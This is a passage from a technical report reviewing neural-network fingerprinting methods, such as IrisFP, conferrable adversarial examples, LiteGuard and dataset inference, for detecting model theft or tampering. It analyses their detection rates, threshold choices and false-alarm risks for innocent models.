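Suppose derived models match on 80 per cent of a group's images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models on 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then d is about 3.8, and the threshold θ is (8 + 1)/(10 + 5) = 0.6, which is two standard deviations from each average. A suspect has to match on at least three images in a group of five to pass. A declares the suspect derived if it passes in a large enough share of the 40 groups, and a share of 45 to 50 per cent worked best.

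Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP on 120 derived and 120 independent models per task. With a ResNet-18 as the protected model, IrisFP's AUC was 0.893 on CIFAR-10, 0.916 on CIFAR-100 and 0.874 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The best competing methods reached 0.799, 0.806 and 0.823. IrisFP's AUC was 0.929 for adversarially trained copies of the CIFAR-10 network, on which the trajectories had failed, but only 0.545 for such copies on Tiny-ImageNet.

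The new location by itself seems to have contributed little. On CIFAR-10, the seeds alone had an AUC of 0.691, barely above IPGuard's 0.675. Selecting the best seeds with the reference models raised the AUC to 0.748. Using selected groups with one common threshold raised it to 0.812, and using separate thresholds raised it to 0.893. Most of the improvement therefore came from grouping the images and from information about other models.

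Neither paper compares AnaFP with IrisFP. AnaFP scored higher on CIFAR-10 (0.957 against 0.893), but IPGuard and the trajectories also scored higher in the AnaFP experiments, so the test models in those experiments may have been easier to tell apart.

### When fragile points are useful

Company A might also worry about someone tampering with its own model. If a cloud provider runs the model for A's customers, the provider could secretly replace it with a compressed version that is cheaper to run, or an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in it. Detecting such tampering requires test points whose labels change when the model is altered even slightly, and a theft test has to avoid those points.

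Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, place test points where K labels tie. Geng and colleagues adopted this idea and added the bias towards one label. Without a bias, sensitivity should intuitively increase with K. If a random alteration breaks an exact tie and every label is equally likely to win, the output label stays the same with probability 1/K, so one query would detect the alteration half the time with two labels and 90 per cent of the time with ten.

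Bai and colleagues give a different, more formal argument. They assume that tampering shifts the probabilities in all directions equally, so that the average change is zero. Their measure of sensitivity then reduces to

S = −Σᵢ yᵢ log yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability that the original model gives to label i. If K labels share the probability equally, S = log K, which rises from 0.69 for two labels to 2.30 for ten. But the tampering has dropped out of the formula, and S would be just as large if nobody had touched the model. It measures how undecided the original model is, so the experiments are better evidence that these points are sensitive.

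In one of those experiments, the attacker altered a CIFAR-10 network so that only selected images changed labels. A single test point detected the tampering in 35.7 per cent of trials with K = 2 and 65.2 per cent with K = 10. With five points and K = 10, detection was perfect for every kind of tampering tested. Attackers who knew 1,000 test points could train the altered model to keep the right labels on all of them, but detection with new points fell by only about 10 per cent.

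*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for steep parts of the boundary, where tampering changes the model's outputs most, and reports better and more efficient detection. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extends tamper detection to large language models. A point whose outputs change greatly under any alteration to the model has a large ε in AnaFP's formula, so AnaFP would have to move it farther from the boundary, or discard it if the upper limit left no room.

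## Recognising models trained on the original's answers

An extracted model is harder to recognise than an altered copy because it contains none of the protected model's weights. Company B could start a new network from its own random weights and train it on the answers that company A's service returns. The network would learn about A's decision boundary only from those answers. In the two-weight example, a model trained this way did not match A's model at A's test point, because A's answers contained no information about w₂.

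Jagielski and colleagues measured how closely such a copy can follow the original. They copied a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and gave the imagined thief every advantage, including the original's exact training images. The table shows the copy's fidelity on three kinds of input.

| Inputs | New starting weights and data order | Same starting weights and data order as the original |
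|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial examples | 67.1% | 73.6% |
| Random noise | 60.2% | 65.7% |

The adversarial examples, made on the original network with the fast gradient sign method, are the inputs most like a fingerprint's test points. Fidelity on them was about 26 percentage points lower than on ordinary images. Using the original's starting weights helped only when its data order was also used. With the starting weights alone, fidelity on adversarial examples was 65.3 per cent.

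### How much of the boundary is passed on

A network trained on another's answers keeps some of the original's decision boundary. Somepalli and colleagues trained student networks on the outputs of teacher networks and compared each student with its teacher on slices of the input space between photographs. They also compared the teacher with a control network, which had the student's design and starting weights but was trained in the ordinary way. Nearly every student was closer to its teacher than the control was. The starting weights can't explain this difference, because the student and control shared them. But these slices provide little information about the unusual directions in which IPGuard places its points.

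How much a student inherits seems to depend on how often the teacher's answers differ from the true labels. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. In one experiment, students inherited almost nothing from a teacher that labelled 99.98 per cent of its Tiny-ImageNet training images correctly. They disagreed with the teacher on 15.1 per cent of test images, compared with 15.3 per cent for control networks.

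They then trained another teacher on randomly altered images. It fitted its training images less closely than the first teacher had, labelling 84 per cent of them correctly, but did better on new images. Its students disagreed with it on 13.6 per cent of test images, compared with 19.6 per cent for the controls. Most of the extra agreement was on images that the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 percentage points, far more than on images it got right. This helps an owner, because a fingerprint consists of unusual answers. However, all these students had the teacher's starting weights, which a thief would not normally know.

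Shams and colleagues looked for inherited mistakes in copies trained from new starting weights. They extracted a copy of each of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks, using 25,000 queries per network, and examined the test images that only one of the 20 originals got wrong. That network's copy gave the same wrong label in about 16 per cent of cases, or 157 images, about eight per network. This figure needs a baseline, because another independent network would probably repeat some of the same errors.

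Inheritance also occurs in language models. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested a Llama-2 model before and after training it on the ordinary outputs of a Mistral model from a different developer. After training, its matching rate rose from 31 to 88 per cent on the Mistral model's fingerprint but fell from 56 to 25 per cent on a competing fingerprint, ZPrint. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of test points.

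A student model usually inherits less from its teacher when it starts from a new random initialisation. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on animal preferences, some students ended up with a stronger preference than every control model. Among these students, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when they shared neither initialisation nor data order.

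### Searching for labels that only copies repeat

IPGuard's test points hardly distinguish extracted models from independent ones. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) found that extracted CIFAR-10 models matched the protected model on 17.6 per cent of these points and independent models on 16.3 per cent. They proposed searching instead for "conferrable" adversarial examples, whose wrong labels carry over from the protected model to models extracted from it, but not to independent models.

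The owner starts by training two pools of networks. For CIFAR-10, each pool held 18 networks of the same design as the protected model. The extracted pool learned from the protected model's answers to the training images, and the independent pool learned from the true labels. Lukas and colleagues then scored each candidate image x with a wrong label t:

C(x, t) = T(S, x, t) × (1 − T(R, x, t))

S is the extracted pool, R is the independent pool, and T is the share of models in a pool that give x the label t. Suppose A alters a photograph of a cat and its network outputs "dog". If 17 of the 18 extracted models and 3 of the 18 independent ones also output "dog", the score is 17/18 × 15/18, or about 0.79. If all 36 models output "dog", the score is zero because the label transfers to the independent models too. The score is also zero if none of the 36 output "dog".

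This score is awkward to maximise, because it changes only when some model switches labels. A small change to a pixel usually leaves it exactly where it was, so gradient descent gets no hint about which way to go. Lukas and colleagues therefore replaced the counts with average probabilities:

E(x) = softmax(S̄(x) × (1 − R̄(x)))

Here S̄(x) and R̄(x) list the average probability that each pool gives to each label, and the multiplication is label by label. If the extracted models give "dog" an average probability of 0.8 and the independent models 0.1, the product for "dog" is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72. At every step the software also sets a random 30 per cent of the models' outputs to zero, presumably so that the search does not rely too heavily on a few of them.

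The search changes the original image x into x′ so as to minimise

L = H(1, maxₜ Eₜ(x′)) − H(M(x), M(x′)) + H(M(x′), S̄(x′))

M is the protected model, and H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when two predictions differ more. The term with E favours images on which some label is highly conferrable. The term with the minus sign pushes the protected model's prediction away from its original answer, and the last term keeps the extracted models' predictions close to the protected model's. The owner records whichever wrong label the protected model gives the finished image, rather than choosing one beforehand. No pixel may change by more than ε, which in many of the experiments was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about six of the usual 255 brightness steps.

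Finally, the owner calculates the original score C for every finished image and keeps those that score at least 0.95. With 18 models in each pool, a single exception in either pool lowers the score to 0.944, so only images with no exceptions remain.

### A perfect ranking with many false matches

Lukas and colleagues compared 100 conferrable points with 100 IPGuard points on ten new extracted and independent CIFAR-10 models. The conferrable points had an AUC of 1.0, and the IPGuard points 0.63.

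The ranking is perfect, but the rate of accidental matches is high. The next table shows matching rates for models outside the pools. The experiment used 100 categories from ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with small pictures.

| Test points | Extracted models | Independent models |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard, CIFAR-10 | 17.6% | 16.3% |
| Conferrable, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | 85% | 42% |
| Conferrable, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.15 | 98% | 75% |
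| Conferrable, ImageNet32, ε = 0.15 | 76–99% | 34–61% |

The conferrability scores were nearly perfect on the models in the pools, but on new models they averaged only 0.49 at ε = 0.01 and 0.24 at ε = 0.15. The search had partly adapted the images to the 36 networks it used. Lukas and colleagues conclude that larger pools might help, but each additional member means training another network.

The fingerprint's labels were most often pairs of similar categories, such as cat and dog or car and lorry. An independent model that misclassifies an altered cat is much more likely to call it a dog than a lorry, so its mistakes often match A's. IPGuard usually aims for the least likely label, which independent models seldom give. But in this experiment, extracted models seldom gave IPGuard's labels either.

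The conferrable fingerprint survived fine-tuning, and it survived pruning as long as the pruned model was still accurate enough to be useful. It also survived three published extraction methods and extraction into networks of other designs. The outcome was different in these cases:

- Adversarial training removed it. Extracted models trained this way matched on only 15 per cent of the points at ε = 0.025, where the threshold was 75 per cent. Independent models matched on more than half, so these copies looked less suspicious than honest networks.
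- Transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network already trained on other pictures, removed it if the thief also had images from A's dataset. It survived when the thief had only CINIC, a larger collection with the same ten categories.
- True labels weakened it. The fingerprint survived when the thief had true labels for up to half of the training images, but matching rates fell as that share grew.

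The copies that escaped detection through adversarial training or transfer learning were about as accurate as the original. Lukas and colleagues suggest accounting for adversarial training when making the test points, but they did not test this.

### A small classifier for every test point

Shams and colleagues also use two pools, but they start from the protected model's natural mistakes. They call their method a watermark, but it is a fingerprint as this report uses the term, because it leaves the model unchanged. The owner collects ordinary images that the protected model gets wrong and slightly alters each one to make the model more confident in the same wrong label. In a preliminary experiment with the 20 small networks, these changes raised the average confidence on inherited errors from 0.61 to 0.97.

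The owner then submits the altered images to 30 extracted and 30 independent models. For each image, the software calculates the average probability each group gives the protected model's wrong label. It keeps the images with the largest difference between the two averages. This requires probabilities, so the method does not work on a service that returns only a label.

Each remaining image gets its own small classifier, trained on the 60 probabilities from the two pools. The classifier is either logistic regression, which learns a cut-off, or Gaussian naive Bayes, which fits a bell curve to each pool's probabilities and picks the pool whose curve fits a new value better. Suppose extracted models give one image the label "dog" with a probability of around 0.7, and independent models with around 0.2. If B's model gives 0.6, the classifier for that image classifies the model as extracted. B's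 final score is the share of classifiers that give this result.

Shams and colleagues tested the method on 20 protected networks. For each, they used 15 new independent models and 15 copies made by a kind of extraction absent from the pool. Retraining means ordinary training on the protected model's answers, and distillation means training on its probabilities. The table gives the results for the bell-curve version.

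| Kinds of extraction in the pool | Kind tested | Copies caught with no false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning and distillation | Retraining | 91% | 0.999 |
| Transfer learning | Retraining | 87% | 0.997 |
| Distillation | Retraining | 21% | 0.890 |
| Retraining | Distillation | 61% | 0.967 |
| Transfer learning and retraining | Distillation | 52% | 0.964 |
| Transfer learning | Distillation | 6% | 0.924 |

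A high AUC can be misleading in a dispute. The AUC in the last row is 0.924, but an owner who wanted no false alarms would have caught only 6 per cent of the copies, because at least one independent model scored higher than nearly all of them.

A test built on the wrong kind of copy can fail completely. When the thief also altered the extracted model, the AUC ranged from 0.996 down to 0.44, depending on how the copies in the pool and the copies being tested had been extracted and disguised. In the worst case, the test caught none of the copies when its threshold was set to allow no false alarms. Shams and colleagues designed the method so that an owner can add new kinds of copy to the pool as they become known, but the owner still has to guess how a thief would have extracted and disguised the model.

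The independent models in these tests had the same designs as those in the pool but different seeds. The results therefore apply to independent models with those designs and may overstate how well the method works on others.

### LiteGuard

Training 60 networks takes a lot of computation if each takes weeks. An earlier method, MetaV, also needs large pools of networks. It trains its test points together with a single neural network, which takes a suspect's answers to all of them as input and classifies the suspect as derived from the original or not. If the pool is small, this network tends to memorise the models in it instead of learning what distinguishes copies in general.

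The method in *LiteGuard* reduces both the number of trained models and the number of values that depend on each other. Each test point x has its own verifier, which turns the suspect's output into a score between 0 and 1:

v(y) = σ(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The numbers y₁, y₂ and so on are the suspect's output, for example its score for each label, and the verifier has one weight for each number. Suppose the weights are 5 for "dog", −5 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. A model that outputs 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat" scores σ(3), or about 0.95, and one that outputs 0.1 and 0.9 scores σ(−4), or about 0.02. The final score is the average over 100 test points.

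The software trains the image and the verifier's weights together. It lowers

0.5 × ℓ(protected model) + 1.0 × ℓ(derived models) + 1.5 × ℓ(independent models)

For the protected and derived models, ℓ is −log v, which is small when the verifier's score is close to 1. For independent models, it is −log(1 − v), which is small when the score is close to 0. The larger weight on the independent models balances the two groups. The formula doesn't require the image to lie near a decision boundary, so the method also works on models that output numbers or sequences instead of labels.

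On CIFAR-100, each test point and its own verifier have 3,072 pixel values and 100 weights to train. MetaV trains more than 300,000 pixel values at once, plus its shared network. When *LiteGuard* made groups of 50 test points share a verifier, the AUC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.936 to 0.853.

To enlarge the pools with little extra computation, the owner adds checkpoints, versions of a network saved during training. For CIFAR-100, training took 600 passes through the data, and the pools included a checkpoint from every twentieth pass after the 400th. The main experiments used only one fully trained network in each pool. The derived pool consisted of the protected model and its checkpoints, with no extracted copies.

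The test set had 100 independent models and 91 derived ones, 15 of them made by distillation. The table shows the AUC for all derived models and for the distilled models alone.

| Task | All derived models | Distilled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 0.936 | 0.786 |
| Predicting a property of proteins | 0.902 | 0.534 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.803 | 0.645 |
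| Generating tables of housing data | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Generating weather sequences | 0.971 | 0.991 |

On images, LiteGuard had the best overall AUC, ahead of adversarial trajectories (0.845), IPGuard (0.708) and MetaV (0.676). Adversarial trajectories did slightly better than LiteGuard on distilled copies, with an AUC of 0.816. On the protein task, LiteGuard hardly distinguished distilled copies from independent models. Distilled copies were easy to recognise in the two tasks where the model generates data, possibly because each answer there consists of many numbers and so gives the copy more information about the original.

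LiteGuard needs far fewer trained networks than MetaV to get similar results. On the molecule task, it reached an AUC of 0.858 with two trained networks per pool, while MetaV needed ten to reach 0.849. With five networks, LiteGuard came close to the result MetaV got with 30. The comparison with a single network per pool is less informative, because MetaV was designed for large pools.

LiteGuard's weaker result on distilled images might be because its pool had no extracted copies. Geng and colleagues included three distilled copies in theirs, and IrisFP had an AUC of 0.927 for distilled copies on CIFAR-100. The two methods also differ in other ways, and each was tested on its own set of models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

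### Why the independent pool matters most

A copy with a new random start can match A's model for two reasons. It may have learned an unusual label from A's answers, or ordinary training on such pictures may lead to that label anyway, in which case an honest competitor's model will match too. The pool of extracted models can't separate these cases, because it shows only which labels the copies repeat. The owner needs independently trained models to find out which of those labels are evidence of copying.

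Training on A's answers is almost the same as training on the true labels if A's service returns only labels and the thief submits A's own training photographs. If A fits 99.98 per cent of its training labels, for example, its answers differ from the true labels for only one photograph in 5,000. New photographs reveal more of A's mistakes, which may be why Lukas and colleagues found higher matching rates in copies extracted with CINIC than with CIFAR-10.

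For tests that use the protected model's natural mistakes, Godinot and colleagues derived a limit on accidental matches. Let e be the protected model's error rate, e′ the independent model's error rate, and δ the share of all inputs on which the two disagree. Among the inputs that the protected model gets wrong, the share on which the independent model gives a different label is at least

(δ − e′)/e

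When the protected model is right, the two models can disagree only if the independent model is wrong, which happens on at most e′ of all inputs. The remaining disagreements must fall on the protected model's mistakes. If both models are wrong on 5 per cent of inputs and disagree on 8 per cent, they must disagree on at least 60 per cent of the protected model's mistakes, so the independent model repeats at most 40 per cent of them. If they disagree on only 6 per cent of inputs, it could repeat up to 80 per cent. The limit therefore gives independent models less protection as models become more alike.

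An owner can easily choose independent models that make the test look better than it is. Lukas and colleagues found that independent models trained on CINIC matched much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. Testing only networks trained on different pictures would therefore underestimate the risk to B, which trained on the same public photographs as A. For training, LiteGuard's main image experiment used checkpoints of a single independent network whose design differed from the protected model's, along with the network itself. The 100 independent test models covered nine designs, but an overall AUC doesn't show how often the test would flag a retrained network with A's design as stolen.

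Using only networks of the protected model's design would not be enough either. On ImageNet32, an independent network of that design matched on 47 per cent of the conferrable points, but a MobileNetV2, which had a different design, had the highest rate, at 61 per cent. It was also the most accurate of the independent models.

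## Setting the threshold and testing innocent models

After choosing its test points, company A has to decide how many matches justify an accusation. Liu and colleagues describe three rules for setting the threshold, each based on models of known origin. Suppose A's fingerprint has 100 test points. Five independent models match A's model on 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 of them, and five models extracted from it match on 60, 75, 85, 90 and 95.

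| Rule | Threshold in this example | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Highest matching rate among independent models | 0.40 | The accuser |
| Average over both groups | 0.515 | Neither, if the groups are equally large |
| Lowest matching rate among extracted models | 0.60 | The suspect |

If company B's classifier matches on 55 points, A can accuse B if the threshold is the highest independent rate or the average, but not if it is the lowest extracted rate.

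The highest independent rate usually gives a low threshold. A thief would have to change a copy heavily to get below 0.40, but an honest network would be flagged if it matched only slightly more often than the five in the pool. The lowest extracted rate protects honest developers better, but a thief can escape by altering a copy until it matches less often than any copy in the pool. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice, and the lowest extracted rate the least useful to a dishonest accuser.

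The average depends on how many models of each kind are in the pool. If there were 20 independent models with the same spread of matching rates and still only five extracted ones, the average would drop to 0.34. The test would then flag some models that the judge knows to be independent, because they match on 40 points. Averaging each group separately and taking the midpoint of the two averages avoids this. The thresholds that Geng and colleagues use in IrisFP also account for the spread within each group.

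All this assumes that extracted models match more often than independent ones, but Lukas and colleagues' adversarially trained copies matched less often. If the pool had included one of these copies, the most cautious of the three rules would have set the threshold so low that it flagged independent models.

Liu and colleagues want a judge to set one threshold for all claims before receiving any. The judge trains a protected model, makes a fingerprint for it and measures how often other models match it. This prevents an accuser from adjusting the threshold to a particular suspect, but it works only if models match different owners' fingerprints at similar rates. In Lukas and colleagues' experiments, independent models matched on 42 per cent of the test points at one setting and 75 per cent at another. A common threshold of 60 per cent would suit the first setting but lead to many false accusations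 at the second.

### What a clean record proves

A test that has never flagged an independent model may still flag the next one. If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance that n independent models all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test raises no false alarms among 80 innocent models, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent if only 10 are tested. A test that wrongly flags one innocent model in four would still raise no false alarms among ten about 6 per cent of the time.

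Cao and colleagues used these same numbers of independent models for each CIFAR dataset and for ImageNet, so IPGuard's perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 50 of the CIFAR models are relevant to B's defence, because the other 30 had different designs. With no false alarms among 50 models, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 5.8 per cent.

The calculation also requires a threshold chosen without looking at the models used to test it. If the judge sets the threshold at the highest matching rate among ten independent models, none of those ten can exceed it, so the judge needs new models to measure the false alarm rate. An eleventh independent model from the same population has a one in eleven chance of exceeding this threshold, ignoring ties.

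The bound of 3.7 per cent applies to future suspects only if they come from the same population as the 80 models, with similar designs, training data and training methods. The 80 include IPGuard's random forests, even though these were far too inaccurate for anyone to mistake them for copies.

The false alarm rate also depends on which model is protected. All 80 models might pass a test on one network's fingerprint, while many honest models match the fingerprint of another network of the same design. Godinot and colleagues therefore average false alarm rates over several protected models.

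### More test points do not replace more models

A could submit 10,000 test points instead of 100. This would measure each model's matching rate more precisely, but A would still not know how much honest models differ from one another. If the test points are a random sample, the variance of the measured matching rate across independent models is

s² + q(1 − q)/k

where s is the standard deviation of the models' true matching rates, q is a typical matching rate and k is the number of test points. Suppose honest models typically match on 30 per cent of points, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. With 100 test points, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 11.0 points. With 10,000, it is 10.0. A hundred times as many queries removes almost none of the variation, because most of it comes from the models.

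Experiments also show little benefit beyond a modest number of queries. In one of Geng and colleagues' tests, IrisFP's AUC rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200, then by less than 1 per cent between 200 and 800. The way the queries were divided mattered more. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 200 queries gave an AUC of 0.842 when split into 10 groups of 20 images and 0.916 when split into 40 groups of five.

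Godinot and colleagues found that most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries. Two methods that compare a model's answers with each other got worse between 100 and 400 queries.

### When most suspects are innocent

Suppose A checks 1,000 classifiers offered online, of which 10 are derived from its own. The test catches 90 per cent of derived models and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, so it flags 9 of the 10 derived models and about 50 of the 990 independent ones. If A accused the owner of every flagged model, about 85 per cent of its accusations would be wrong.

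A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal, but establishing one requires testing many models. The last column of the table shows how many independent models must be tested, with no false alarms, before the 95 per cent upper bound on the false alarm rate is as low as the stated rate.

| False alarm rate | Independent models flagged | Share of flagged models that are derived | Clean tests needed |
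|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 15% | 59 |
| 1% | about 10 | 48% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 90% | 2,995 |

None of the experiments on image classifiers described so far used even 299 independent models for one task.

Other evidence can change the picture. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the test by the ratio of the two detection rates:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of derived models flagged / share of independent models flagged)

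Here the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. When A screens the whole market, the odds before the test are 10 to 990, and a match raises them to 18 to 99. If instead a former employee of A took the weights to B, and a judge already thinks it as likely as not that B used them, a match raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. A match is therefore much more convincing when there are other signs of guilt than when the suspect was found by a search.

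Published figures can hide this problem, because researchers usually test about as many derived models as independent ones. *AttnDiff* (2026) presents a fingerprint for language models based on attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a text to each other. In one test, it flagged all 36 derived models and 8 of the 33 unrelated ones, a false alarm rate of 24 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged models that were derived, was 82 per cent. At the same rates, a search of 1,000 models containing 10 copies would flag all 10 copies and about 240 innocent models, and the precision would be 4 per cent. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but could miss some copies.

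*LiteGuard* recommends treating a match as a first screening, because a false accusation can cause needless legal proceedings and damage a developer's reputation. Follow-up could include more test points, other kinds of evidence and a decision by a third party. More test points are probably the least useful of these. If an honest model matches because its developer used similar data, it will probably also match on new points of the same kind.

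### Honest models that resemble the original

The false alarm rate depends heavily on which honest models a researcher tests. A network for the same task with a different design, trained on different data, is usually easy to clear. B's defence is harder to test because B used the same design and the same public photographs as A.

In *Characteristic Examples*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested 20 such networks on CIFAR-10. The networks had the protected model's design and almost the same accuracy, but different random starting weights. To make the fingerprint images, the software started with random noise, picked a label at random and adjusted the pixels until the protected model gave that label with near certainty. This search continues far into the label's region, so the images are not boundary points.

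Wang and colleagues tried two changes to this search. They added random noise to the protected model's weights, which favours images that an altered copy will label the same way. They also filtered coarse patterns out of the image. These patterns influence most image classifiers, so removing them favours images that other networks will label differently. The table shows the average matching rates for some of the versions.

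| How the images were made | Retrained networks | Copies with 95% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 68% | 38% |
| With strong noise in the weights | 96% | 98% |
| With a filter | 28% | 63% |
| With a filter and moderate noise | 51% | 94% |

Random guessing would match on about 10 per cent of the points, but innocent retrained networks matched on 28 to 96 per cent. With the basic search, they matched more often than heavily pruned copies did, so a high matching rate would have pointed to the wrong models. Even in the version with the best separation, innocent networks matched on an average of half the points, so some may have matched more often.

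On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reported an AUC of 1 for the filtered images and concluded that these images cause no false alarms if the threshold is set correctly. But at one setting, VGG-19, an independent network, matched the protected model on 98 of the 100 points, while the pruned copies matched it on all 100. The test included only seven independent networks, so even if none caused a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 35 per cent. None of the seven was a retrained network with the protected model's architecture.

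### Testing whether a model learned from the owner's data

Some owners care more about their data than about their network. A hospital, for instance, may have spent years collecting labelled scans, and a thief could train a new network on them. *Dataset Inference* (2021) proposes a test for this, based on the idea that training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, leaving them farther from it than other examples of the same kind. A model that learned from the owner's data, directly or through a copy, should keep some of this difference.

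In the version that needs only labels, the owner measures distance by what the paper calls a blind walk. The software changes a picture in equal steps along a random direction until the model's label changes. It records the number of steps and repeats the walk in other directions to get a list of distances for each picture.

The owner first does this on the protected model, with private training pictures and with public ones. A small second network learns from these lists to score private pictures higher than public ones. The owner then repeats the walks on the suspect model and compares the average scores of the two groups. If the private pictures score so much higher that chance is an unlikely explanation, the owner declares the model stolen; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

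*Dataset Inference* reports more than 99 per cent confidence from as few as 50 private pictures. The walks need up to 30,000 queries for 100 pictures.

This test could not settle the dispute between A and B, because both companies trained on the same public photographs. B's network would have learned from the pictures that A submits, so a positive result would be correct but would not show theft. The owner's data have to be private, but even that is not enough.

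### False alarms from similar data

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, examined the linear classifier that the original paper had used to justify the method. Each input consists of a part that indicates its label and D random numbers with variance σ², which are noise. During training, the classifier adds every input, including its noise, to its weights, with a plus or minus sign according to the label.

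When the trained classifier scores one of its own training inputs, it multiplies that input's noise by the copy stored in the weights. This increases the margin, the score in favour of the correct label, by Dσ² on average. A new input gets no such increase. The owner can therefore compare the average margins of private and public inputs and call a model stolen if the averages differ by more than Dσ²/2.

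The margins of individual inputs vary widely, however, because the weights also contain the noise of all the other training inputs. If the owner uses k private inputs and each model has m training inputs, the chance of falsely accusing an honest classifier is

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 50,000 training inputs and D = 10, the false alarm rate is 49 per cent for 10 private inputs and still 31 per cent for 10,000. A larger D would lower it, but the noise would also drown out the useful part. Under the assumptions Szyller and colleagues make about the strength of the signal, a classifier can be 99.9 per cent accurate with D = 10 but at most 62 per cent accurate with D = 1,000.

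They then tested real networks. The original experiments used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures as the private data and its 10,000 test pictures as the public data, and trained both the innocent model and the small second network on the public pictures. Szyller and colleagues considered this too favourable to the method. They randomly split the 50,000 pictures in half, trained the protected model on one half and an innocent model on the other, and kept the same public pictures. They did the same with CIFAR-100.

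The next table shows the results with 10 private pictures. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if private pictures had no advantage.

| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Score difference, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-10 | p-value, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | 87% | 1.62 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent, trained on the other half | 87% | 1.14 | about 10⁻⁸ | about 0.01 |
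| Innocent, trained on the public pictures | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The test flagged as stolen a model that had not been trained on any of the private pictures, with a p-value on CIFAR-10 of about one in a hundred million. The p-value accounts for chance in which pictures the owner sampled but not for differences between innocent models, so a test can produce a tiny p-value and still have a high false alarm rate.

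Using more private pictures made the false accusation stronger. In the linear example, more inputs reduce the false alarm rate because the errors average out, so the false alarms on real networks must have a different cause. Szyller and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data have boundaries at similar distances from any given picture, and they prove a version of this for a standard type of network. This explains why the innocent model looked like the protected one, but it doesn't fully explain why private pictures scored higher than public ones on a model trained on neither. CIFAR-10's training and test pictures may differ slightly in a way that the second network learned to recognise.

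Neither enlarging the second network nor giving it more data, including some from the innocent model's half, removed the false alarms. The method also missed real thefts. When a thief used adversarial training on the stolen pictures, the p-value was 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the model passed as innocent. Adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100.

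Honest companies can easily end up with similar data. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two firms that buy synthetic financial records for the same region from one vendor, which generates a separate set for each client. Two developers in a narrow field may also independently collect examples of the same thing.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Holmes*, found the same problem in networks that start from public ones. They fine-tuned two public ImageNet-trained networks, a VGG16 and a ResNet-18, on different halves of CIFAR-10's training pictures. They also fine-tuned a second VGG16 on a noisy version of the first one's pictures. Dataset inference flagged the ResNet-18 as stolen from the first VGG16, and both VGG16 networks as stolen from the ResNet-18, with p-values from 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁴⁸.

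Two companies in this position could each appear to prove that the other was the thief. The networks shared only the ImageNet pictures from their earlier training and the kind of pictures used for fine-tuning. They had different designs and different starting weights.

### When both models start from the same base

Suppose a research laboratory publishes a trained network under a licence that lets anyone fine-tune and sell it. A and B each do so with their own pictures. B's classifier is derived from the laboratory's network but independent of A's, so calling it "derived" or "independent" requires naming the network it is being compared with.

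If the laboratory fingerprints its network and B's classifier matches, the test has correctly detected that B's classifier derives from that network, though B has done nothing wrong. If A fingerprints its own classifier and B's matches because both inherited the same piece of boundary from the laboratory, the match is a false alarm, even though the two tests might use the same images.

The reference pool has to fit the claim being tested. The independent models can be networks trained from scratch if theaim is to test whether a suspect comes from the laboratory's network, but they should include other fine-tuned versions of that network, made without access to A's classifier, if the claim is that the suspect comes from A's. Networks trained from scratch would probably match A's classifier less often than B's does, so a threshold based on them would be too low. A could fine-tune the public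 network several times on different pictures and drop any test points that these versions match. The remaining points would be more specific to A's own work, but there might be few of them, since fine-tuning often changes a network only slightly.

Many experiments leave out independent models that started from the same public model as the protected one. Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP on a vision transformer that they had fine-tuned from a public one, and it reached an AUC of 0.887. But their 120 independent models were all trained from scratch, and none was a vision transformer. The AUC therefore measures how well the test separates copies from unrelated networks, and is little evidence of how well it would separate them from the model of a competitor who started from the same public transformer.

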